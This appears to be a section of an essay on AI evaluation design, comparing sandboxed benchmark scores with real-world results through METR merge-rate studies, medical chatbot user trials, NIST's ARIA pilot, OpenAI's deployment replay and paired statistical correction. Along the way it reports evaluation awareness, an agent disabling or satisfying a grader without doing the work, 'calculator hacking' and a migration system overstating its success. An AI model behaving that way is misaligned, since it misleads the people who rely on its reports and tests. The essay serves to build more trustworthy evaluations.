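Even after testing the agent on its own bugs, the company doesn't know how many of the fixes its developers would accept. The most direct check on a test is to compare its scores with results from deployment, or from something close to it. If the scores predict those results well, the protections have done little harm, however artificial the test looks. If they predict poorly, the protections may not be the cause, because a test can also differ from real use in its scoring, tasks and the people involved.

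### What a good comparison needs

The protected test and the measurement of results in use should cover the same model version and draw tasks from the same population, and someone should judge the real outcome without relying on the test. Otherwise a gap between the two results is hard to explain. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, gives an example from early 2025. A METR trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The developers in the trial worked with AI on their own projects, while the agents in the benchmark worked alone on old issues and a program graded them, so nobody could say which difference explained the contrast.

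Even results from one deployment may not carry over to another. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration change that improved a system's classification of users' intentions by 4.6 points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second, and had no effect in a third.

One database migration shows why the outcome needs an independent judge. Of 216 pieces checked against a real Oracle database, only 108 were demonstrably correct. The others weren't necessarily wrong, but the migration system had overstated its success. Another AI model isn't always a dependable judge either. In the same project, one changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of items when it saw them again.

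### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's 2026 study meets these conditions better than most studies. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The issues came from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Five models wrote the changes. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of stronger models have been released since.

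METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from an AI. It also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged (accepted into their code) years before. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these, so some of their rejections must reflect personal taste or the artificial setting. To adjust for this, METR divided every approval rate by 0.68.

The automatic tests passed more of the models' attempts than the maintainers would have merged. The gap averaged 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 after it. Together, these gaps imply that about 58 percent of the attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23 percent before the adjustment and 33 percent after it.

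The adjustment is uncertain because the 68 percent approval rate for human work is based on 47 changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points. A true rate of 55 percent would make the adjusted gap about 16 points, and a true rate of 81 percent would make it about 30. The gap is therefore real for these projects, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests. The gap also ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may reflect the project's high standards or just a strict reviewer.

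Automatic scoring is the best explanation for this gap. The maintainers reviewed the same changes that the tests scored, so a different choice of tasks or a missing tool can't explain it. Leaked answers don't explain it well either, since an agent that remembered the original fix should have done well on both the tests and the review. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included code that didn't follow the project's standards, changes that broke something else and, in some cases, failure to solve the problem.

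Part of the gap may come from how METR ran the agents. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But it also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

Automatic tests can also reject valid work, as OpenAI found in its audits of coding benchmarks. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It looked at 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that overly strict tests had little effect on METR's results.

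In an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. In the later study, maintainers approved about 39 percent of test-passing changes. At that rate, all four would be rejected about 14 percent of the time, so the two results are compatible, even though "none of 15" sounds much worse than 39 percent. The 2025 review was also stricter, because it counted missing tests and documentation as faults. METR estimated that the four changes needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. A company with looser standards might have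 used some of the four without further work.

The gap can be smaller when reviewers ask a narrower question. In *SecProbe* (2026), experts assessed whether coding agents' repairs had removed security flaws, which is closer to what the tests check than whether a maintainer would want the code. They judged 8 of the 100 repairs that passed the tests to be incomplete. The true number may be higher, since the experts seem to have reviewed only the repairs on which two AI judges disagreed.

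A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of outcomes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. For the company, a better measure might be whether the customer who reported a bug stops seeing it.

There is less evidence about newer models. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent on the hardest part of a benchmark whose pass criteria came from more than 20 maintainers. Hyrax's headline claims that 86.6 percent of AI-written changes fail, but that figure applies only to tasks chosen for their difficulty. There is also no ordinary test score for the same tasks, so the result can't show whether the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments has changed.

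### Models alone and with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people make medical decisions with a language model's help. Doctors wrote ten new scenarios about everyday medical problems. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

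The table shows how often the correct answer survived each stage.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of about 26 points, happened partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The second drop was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were poor at picking the correct ones.

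The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. On the choice of care, the models alone were right 56.3 percent of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2 percent of the time, which was no better than the control group.

The clearest cause of this gap is that the tests of the models alone left out users. The scenarios were the same with and without participants, and the models couldn't have memorized them because they were new. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 standard medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results.

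They also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, as an evaluator might do in a sealed test. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, reproducing roughly half of the total drop. But across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real people's scores, so they didn't show which scenarios would cause trouble. The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. A protected test with simulated users may therefore produce a more realistic average than a test with no users, but still give little warning of where people will go wrong.

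The study is limited because its participants read about an illness they didn't have, and its data date from August to October 2024. A newer model might ask better questions and recover some of the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap.

Later studies haven't settled this. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors. It leaves open whether patients could safely use the models unsupervised. Neither study repeats the comparison between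 a model alone and a model used by members of the public.

The size of the gap probably also depends on the users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. Medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of suggestions, so a test of the model alone may be a better guide to its value for them than for the public.

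A model that improves accuracy overall can still mislead even experts when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 736 decisions by 46 physicians, who weren't told in advance that some of the model's answers were incorrect.

### What an average leaves out

An accurate average can still be a poor guide for a particular user. If the company's agent fixes 98 percent of 900 routine bugs but only 18 percent of 100 bugs in the payment system, its overall score is 90 percent. That score doesn't show that the agent fails on most of the bugs that could cost customers money.

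The pattern of failures also matters when an agent repeats a task. Two agents can both score 97 percent, one because it always fails on the same 3 percent of tasks and the other because it fails at random 3 percent of the time on every task. If both have to do each task correctly four times in a row, the first will succeed on 97 percent of the tasks, but the second will succeed on only 0.97⁴, or 89 percent. A job with 20 steps that each have a 97 percent chance of success will succeed only 54 percent of the time.

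*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The highest consistent score was 92.4 percent, and the lowest among the models the paper charts was 18.6 percent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score to GPT-6.2 Astra.

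The stricter scoring rule caused the drop. Kelly and colleagues publish only about a fifth of the questions, but that can't explain the drop, because both scores come from the same questions. The exam is also not a record of real use. The researchers accepted an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong, so a model that scores 86 percent here is probably more consistent on ordinary requests.

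Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a company whose agent reads screenshots has more reason to worry about the result than one whose agent only edits text.

### Where test scores held up

A test can overstate how useful every model is and still rank the models correctly. METR's 2026 study allows a rough check of this. For each model, METR estimated a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time.

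| Model | Time horizon, automatic tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first of the five models in both columns. GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last, apparently because the maintainers disliked the quality of its code. Of the ten pairs of models, six are in the same order in both columns, three are reversed and one is tied in the second. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks have similar lengths, so the smaller differences may be noise.

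The 2025 study is more encouraging about the choice of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 38 percent of real issues, which took people 1.3 hours on average. This is close to what METR's own test tasks implied, where the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a person about an hour. When a program scored both, the artificial tasks predicted performance on real ones fairly well. This is also a reason to attribute the low number of usable changes to the scoring rather than to harder tasks.

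It is less certain whether test scores and results in use improve at the same rate. In METR's data, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so there may be no difference.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post about METR's results, shows that a flat line fits the merge rates slightly better than a rising one, and concludes that models' programming ability hadn't improved for over a year. Five models are far too few to support this conclusion, and not all of them were their developers' best. The post acknowledges in a postscript that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

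Other field evidence suggests that work with AI has improved along with the scores. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models probably speed developers up, although problems with the trial make the size of the effect uncertain. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. A small but growing share of contributors' working days produced output that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This is weaker evidence than a trial because AI models estimated the hours, and Codex contributors may use AI more skillfully than most developers.

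### Isolating the effect of protection

None of these comparisons varies a protection while keeping everything else the same, so none directly measures how much protection reduces validity. METR's main study used a public benchmark, and Bean and colleagues gave the models the same new scenarios with and without users. Protection may still contribute indirectly to the gap between test scores and results in use, because secrecy favors tasks that a program can score and sealed sandboxes usually leave out real people. But public tests that run on an open network often use automatic scoring and leave out users too.

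The company could extend its earlier comparison of the sandbox with its own tools by having developers review both sets of fixes without knowing which was which. If they accepted 40 percent of each set, the sandbox would have made little difference for this purpose. If they accepted 30 percent of the fixes from the sandbox and 40 percent of those from normal use, the company would know that sealing the environment changed the quality of the work as well as the test score.

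Checking whether protected scores rank agents correctly is harder because it requires several agents. With only five, the correlation between test scores and results in use would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. An evaluator could easily miss a useful relationship with so few agents, and an apparent difference between a protected test and an open one could be due to chance.

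## Combining protected and realistic tests

Evaluators can use separate tests for tamper resistance and representativeness. The company choosing a coding agent could test five agents on secret bugs in a sandbox, then have its developers work with the best two for a month. The first stage makes it hard for a vendor to inflate its score, and the second shows how the agents perform with real tools and people.

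The first stage of this design can eliminate agents for the wrong reason. For example, an agent might do badly in the sandbox because it can't look anything up there, and so be rejected before the stage where it can. The company can limit this risk by setting a low passing score for the sandbox, or by also advancing one rejected agent, chosen at random.

European car regulation is a precedent for adding a realistic test to a protected one. A laboratory test on rollers is repeatable, but manufacturers can tune a car to it. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation measured 15 modern diesel cars on the road and found that their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the legal limit. A year later, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected laboratory tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

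The EU kept the laboratory test, and from September 2017 it also required new models to pass a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment. At first, a diesel car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer on the road. The permitted ratio for new models fell to 1.43 in 2020 and 1.1 in 2023. Diesel cars approved under these rules have emitted far less in independent road measurements, though some still emit much more in conditions the road test doesn't cover. AI evaluators could also set a permitted gap between the two kinds of test before seeing any results.

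### NIST's three-stage pilot

NIST tried a three-stage design in the 2024 pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025), by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organizations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios required an application to plan a trip, plan a meal, or discuss a TV series without spoiling the plot.

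These harmless tasks stand in for riskier ones. In the pilot's plan, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) use spoilers as a proxy for information that an application should withhold, such as details of dangerous biological materials. This lets ordinary people test a safeguard without handling anything dangerous. But an application that withholds spoilers may not withhold other information equally well, and the pilot didn't test whether it does.

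The stages differ in who writes the prompts:

1. In model testing, NIST sends a fixed script to check that the application works as claimed.
2. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled. Any adult living in the United States could join.
3. In field testing, people use the application for their own purposes, such as planning a meal around their own dietary restrictions.

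Trained annotators then judge the conversations. The red teamers and field testers also fill in questionnaires.

Some of the pilot's rules prevented certain kinds of gaming. Each organization could enter only one application per scenario, so it couldn't enter several versions and publish the best score. Every application had to go through all three stages. Participants also couldn't advertise their results, which removed much of the reason to cheat. However, NIST accessed the applications through an API, so the developers could have seen the prompts.

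Schwartz and colleagues argue that contamination is less likely in field testing because a developer can't easily anticipate the varied prompts of thousands of testers. The pilot was much smaller. *Branching Out* (2025), by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, reports results for three of the applications, based on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers and on annotations of 196 sessions.

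The table shows the risk that the application would give invalid or unreliable answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The travel planner looked nearly perfect in the scripted test, where annotators found no out-of-date information. They found some in the other two stages, and they marked the field-test answers down heavily for superfluous information. The script had only five travel prompts, all about a trip to Baltimore, so it could easily have missed problems that appeared when people asked about other places.

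In field testing, people typically rated the TV guide in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They didn't report seeing spoilers, yet annotators marked some of the same conversations as breaking the rules. The testers may have missed spoilers for episodes they hadn't watched. The annotators may also have counted conversations where the application withheld information it was allowed to give, which also broke the rules, while the question testers answered was only about spoilers.

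The meal planner shows the opposite pattern, doing worst in the scripted test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the application may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. The prompts that NIST (2025) published make the last two explanations plausible. Several begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which would make little sense to an application that had not seen the previous message. If NIST had used the scripted test to eliminate applications, it would have rejected one that field testers liked.

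These differences are suggestive at best. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the meal planner's high scores come from small samples, and they give no margins of error. They also advise against ranking the applications, which performed different tasks. Each application's overall score is the worst of its three stage scores, so a good result in one stage can't hide a bad one in another, but a single flawed stage can determine the outcome.

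Realistic conversations also take more work to grade. Across the whole pilot, annotators checked 741 times whether an application had broken a rule, and 111 times they couldn't tell.

NIST has continued to develop staged testing. A draft four-stage method for designing tests around a system's real-world risks was open for comment in August 2026 (UMBC, 2026). In September, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

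### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can test a new model on requests that people really made. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 as a way to get around evaluation awareness and anticipate misbehavior. The fullest account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covers releases up to GPT-5.4 in 2026. The method has five steps:

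1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for the AI grader, and use it to count each kind of misbehavior. The resulting rates are the forecast.
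5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The last step, which is rare in AI evaluation, turns a safety test into a forecast that can be proved wrong. A regulator could ask developers to file such forecasts before each release.

Replayed conversations are also hard to tell from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each conventional test in the comparison, including SWE-bench. The terms r and f in the formula for bias from evaluation awareness are therefore almost equal, which leaves little room for a model to behave better in the replay than in real use.

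### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which OpenAI collects from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

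Comparing the difficult prompts with replay isn't quite fair, because they have different purposes. The prompts test how a model handles requests that are likely to cause problems, while replay estimates how often problems will occur. The OpenAI report on GPT-5.4 warns that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent average use.

A tougher baseline assumes that each category's rate will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. Replay did better where the rate changed a lot and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such categories, but an evaluator can't know in advance which categories those will be.

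The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that a perfect replica would have reduced this error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

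The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also only partly blind. The researchers registered a first set before the release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts six weeks later. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, but the model was already public. After seeing the outcomes, they also corrected two errors in the figures for the comparison methods, and both corrections made replay look worse.

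The forecast and the outcome could agree and both be wrong, because the same AI grader produced both. If the grader misses half of deceptive replies, it will probably do so both before and after release. The company could check for this by having people read a random sample of replies, including some the grader passed.

### The limits of replay

Privacy rules limited the sample to conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details from these conversations. The main study also left out business accounts, API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Its forecasts are therefore a poor guide for a company whose developers would use an agent in several of these ways.

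Old conversations may not represent future ones either. People give a more capable model harder work, and they use new tools to make requests that nobody made before. Using the most recent conversations should help, but it can't show how users will adapt to a model they haven't tried. Each replay also stops after one reply, so it misses problems that develop over a long exchange.

OpenAI also doesn't expect its replays to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Red teaming and difficult prompts are still necessary for those.

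Agent sessions are the hardest to replay because the files and websites the agents used have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

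The simulated sessions fooled an AI judge 11.6 percent of the time with none of this help and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it. A rate of 50 percent would mean the judge was guessing. This is impressive, but the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge over eight rounds, and a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed. The original session is also less useful when the new model departs from it, and the model is likely to do so in the cases where a developer most needs the forecast.

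Only the developer has the conversations, so outsiders have to trust its sampling and grading. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were surprisingly good for such old data, off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the categories most connected with agents than in the others.

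Public conversations also bring back the risk of contamination, because developers could train on them. An evaluator could avoid this by collecting new conversations with users' consent and keeping them private, or by running the test on the developer's own data in an enclave that neither side controls.

The company can use replay on a small scale without OpenAI's data. If its developers already work with an older agent, it can restore the code as it was at the start of each saved session and give the new agent the same request. These requests will be vague and varied because they come from real work, and no vendor except the old agent's will have seen them. That vendor may have seen them, which would give its next model an unfair advantage in the comparison.

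### Correcting a large sandbox test with a small realistic one

Realistic runs are often too slow, expensive or risky to repeat thousands of times. Sandbox runs are cheaper, but their conditions may bias the score. An evaluator can combine the two by running a small random sample of cases both ways and using the difference in scores to correct the overall sandbox score.

Suppose the company draws 2,000 cases at random from its past bugs and runs the agent on them in a sandbox, where it passes 70 percent. The company then draws another 150 at random and runs the agent on each one both in the sandbox and in realistic conditions. The agent passes 4 percent of these only in realistic conditions and 10 percent only in the sandbox. The two results agree on the remaining 86 percent.

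The corrected estimate is the sandbox average plus the average paired difference:

estimate = S + D = 70% + (4% − 10%) = 64%

S is the pass rate on the 2,000 sandbox cases. For each paired case, the difference is 1 if the agent passes only in realistic conditions, −1 if it passes only in the sandbox, and 0 otherwise. D is the average of these differences.

The 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/2,000 + V/150)

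where V is the variance of the paired differences, 0.04 + 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.1364. This gives a margin of about 6.2 points. If the company used only the 150 realistic runs and they had a pass rate of 64 percent, the margin would be about 7.7 points. To get a margin of 6.2 points from realistic runs alone, it would need about 227 of them.

Pairing cancels some of the luck in which cases are drawn. Suppose the 150 bugs happen to be easy, and the agent passes 74 percent of them in the sandbox and 68 percent in realistic conditions. The realistic runs alone would give an estimate of 68 percent, but the difference between the two conditions is still −6 points, so the corrected estimate stays at 64 percent.

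Robotics researchers use the same idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Tests on a physical robot are slow, so *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few trials run both in reality and in simulation with many run only in simulation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) explains that extra simulations can't narrow the margin below a floor, which depends on how much the paired differences vary. In the company's case, the floor is 5.9 points and the margin is already 6.2, so even a million more sandbox runs would barely help. Any further money would be better spent on paired runs.

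The simple margin formula becomes unreliable when very few pairs disagree. If all 150 pairs agreed, it would give a margin of zero, as if the correction were perfectly certain. *Beyond Binary Success* uses a more conservative interval that is valid for any number of runs.

The correction can also fail for reasons the margin doesn't reflect. The most likely is that the paired cases aren't a random sample. If the company chooses the 150 bugs that are easiest to set up with live tools, live tools may matter least for those bugs, which would make the correction too small. Both samples also have to come from the kind of work the agent will do. If the company draws only from last year's bugs and then starts a new product, neither sample will represent the new work.

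The realistic runs must also be trustworthy, because the method treats their results as the truth. If the agent finds leaked answers online during those runs, the correction will inflate the estimate. If the automatic tests accept bad fixes in both settings, the errors will cancel in the difference between the two results, so the correction won't remove them from the estimate. The company should therefore have developers review some of the fixes.

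Sometimes the correction makes the estimate less precise. If the two settings disagreed on 25 percent of cases instead of 14, with the same average difference, the margin would be 8.2 points. The company would then get a more precise estimate from the 150 realistic runs alone.

Repeating the same few cases cannot replace sampling more of them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) therefore tests agents that operate a computer on cases sampled from more than 8,000 configurations of each scenario.

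Another agent may depend more on live tools, so it needs its own paired runs. The company should choose the 150 cases after the vendor has committed to a version for testing. If the vendor knew which cases would get a realistic run, it could tune the agent to them and distort the correction applied to the other cases.

### Matching the test to the decision

How much realism to give up for protection depends on what the decision-maker can undo. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A benchmark used as a compass can show researchers whether a model is improving, even if the score is somewhat inflated, while one used as a certificate has to justify trust in a particular level of performance. A developer misled by a compass may waste a training cycle, but the harm from a wrong certificate usually falls on people who had no part in the test.

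Koyejo points out that a product team can run a pilot and watch what happens. For a month, the company could have the agent propose fixes for low-risk bugs, with a developer approving each one and able to reverse it. A vendor would find this hard to game because it doesn't know which bugs will come up, so most of the company's budget should go toward making the tests realistic. But before the pilot starts, the company should use a protected copy of its systems to test for mistakes that nobody can reverse, such as leaking customers' data.

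Product teams seem to make similar choices. In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, paired 17 organizations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The testers simulated unusual situations in 10 cases, used data specific to the application in 9, and used standard benchmarks in only 5. People reviewed the results in 14. The foundation didn't see the test results, so the pilot shows what organizations considered useful, but not which tests best predicted real performance.

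Regulators can rarely rely on a trial of this kind. They may have to decide before anyone has used the system, and developers will optimize for whatever standard regulators set. Koyejo concludes that regulators need evidence that is comparable across developers, open to challenge and resistant to strategic behavior, or else a way to keep deployment controlled and reversible.

I think a regulator should therefore start with protection. It could publish the test's design but keep the questions private, draw the questions after the developer has submitted its final version, and control the machine or use an enclave. It should then run a smaller realistic test on a random sample. If the gap between the two scores exceeds a permitted limit, the regulator could investigate before approving the system. It could also approve a limited release first and keep the power to withdraw the system, which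 would make its decision more like the company's.

Problems arise when a score produced for one decision is used for another. A developer may put an internal progress score in a sales announcement, where buyers read it as a certificate. ARIA's scores could be misused in the same way, though GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the program doesn't certify anything.

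### A checklist for designing or auditing a test

The steps are listed in the order an evaluator should take them. An auditor can ask for a dated record of each, because several lose their value if the evaluator takes them after seeing the results.

1. Write down the decision, the target conditions and the cost of being wrong in each direction.
2. List who could gain from a false score and how they could produce one. Include the model itself.
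3. Choose a protection for each route, and note which condition of use it changes. Drop any protection that changes an important condition without blocking a likely route.
4. Define the population of real cases, including the dull and badly described ones. Set some aside that nobody has used for development.
5. Fix the model version, harness, scoring rules, number of submissions and permitted gap. Then draw the test cases at random.
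6. Check the environment. Confirm that each task has a solution within the rules, try to break out of the sandbox, and search it for answers.
7. Run the protected test, and run a random subset under realistic conditions too. If these runs need the live internet, use a monitor that can stop them.
8. Have people who don't know the source or the automatic score review a random sample of passes and failures.
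9. Report the corrected estimate with its margin of error, the results for important kinds of task, the number of stopped runs, and who had access to the questions.
10. After deployment, compare the forecast with what happened. Repeat the test when the model, tools or users change.

A small company can do most of this on a small budget. Steps 1 to 5 take a few hours and a spreadsheet, and even 50 paired runs would reveal a large gap between the sandbox and normal use. If the budget doesn't cover everything, I would reduce the number of sandbox runs before cutting the human review, since more runs can't fix a faulty scoring rule.

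The table lists signs that a test has lost one of the two properties. Most of these signs can also have innocent causes, so the table includes a check for each.

| Sign | Property in doubt | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is much higher on old questions than on matched new ones | Tamper resistance | Whether a control model shows the same drop |
| The agent passes tasks that are broken or leave out a requirement | Tamper resistance | Transcripts, for remembered or looked-up answers |
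| The agent succeeds in far fewer steps than the task should take | Tamper resistance | Whether it disabled or satisfied the grader without doing the work |
| The tested version differs from the released one, or the vendor tried many versions | Tamper resistance | Results of the released version on fresh questions |
| Sandbox and realistic runs often disagree on the same cases | Representativeness | Which missing tool, page or person explains the disagreements |
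| The model labels test sessions as tests much more often than real ones | Representativeness | Whether its behavior changes when the evaluator removes the clues |
| Users reject work that passed the test | Representativeness | Whether the scoring rules leave out something users need |
| Recent requests no longer resemble the test cases | Representativeness | Scores on a new random sample of requests |
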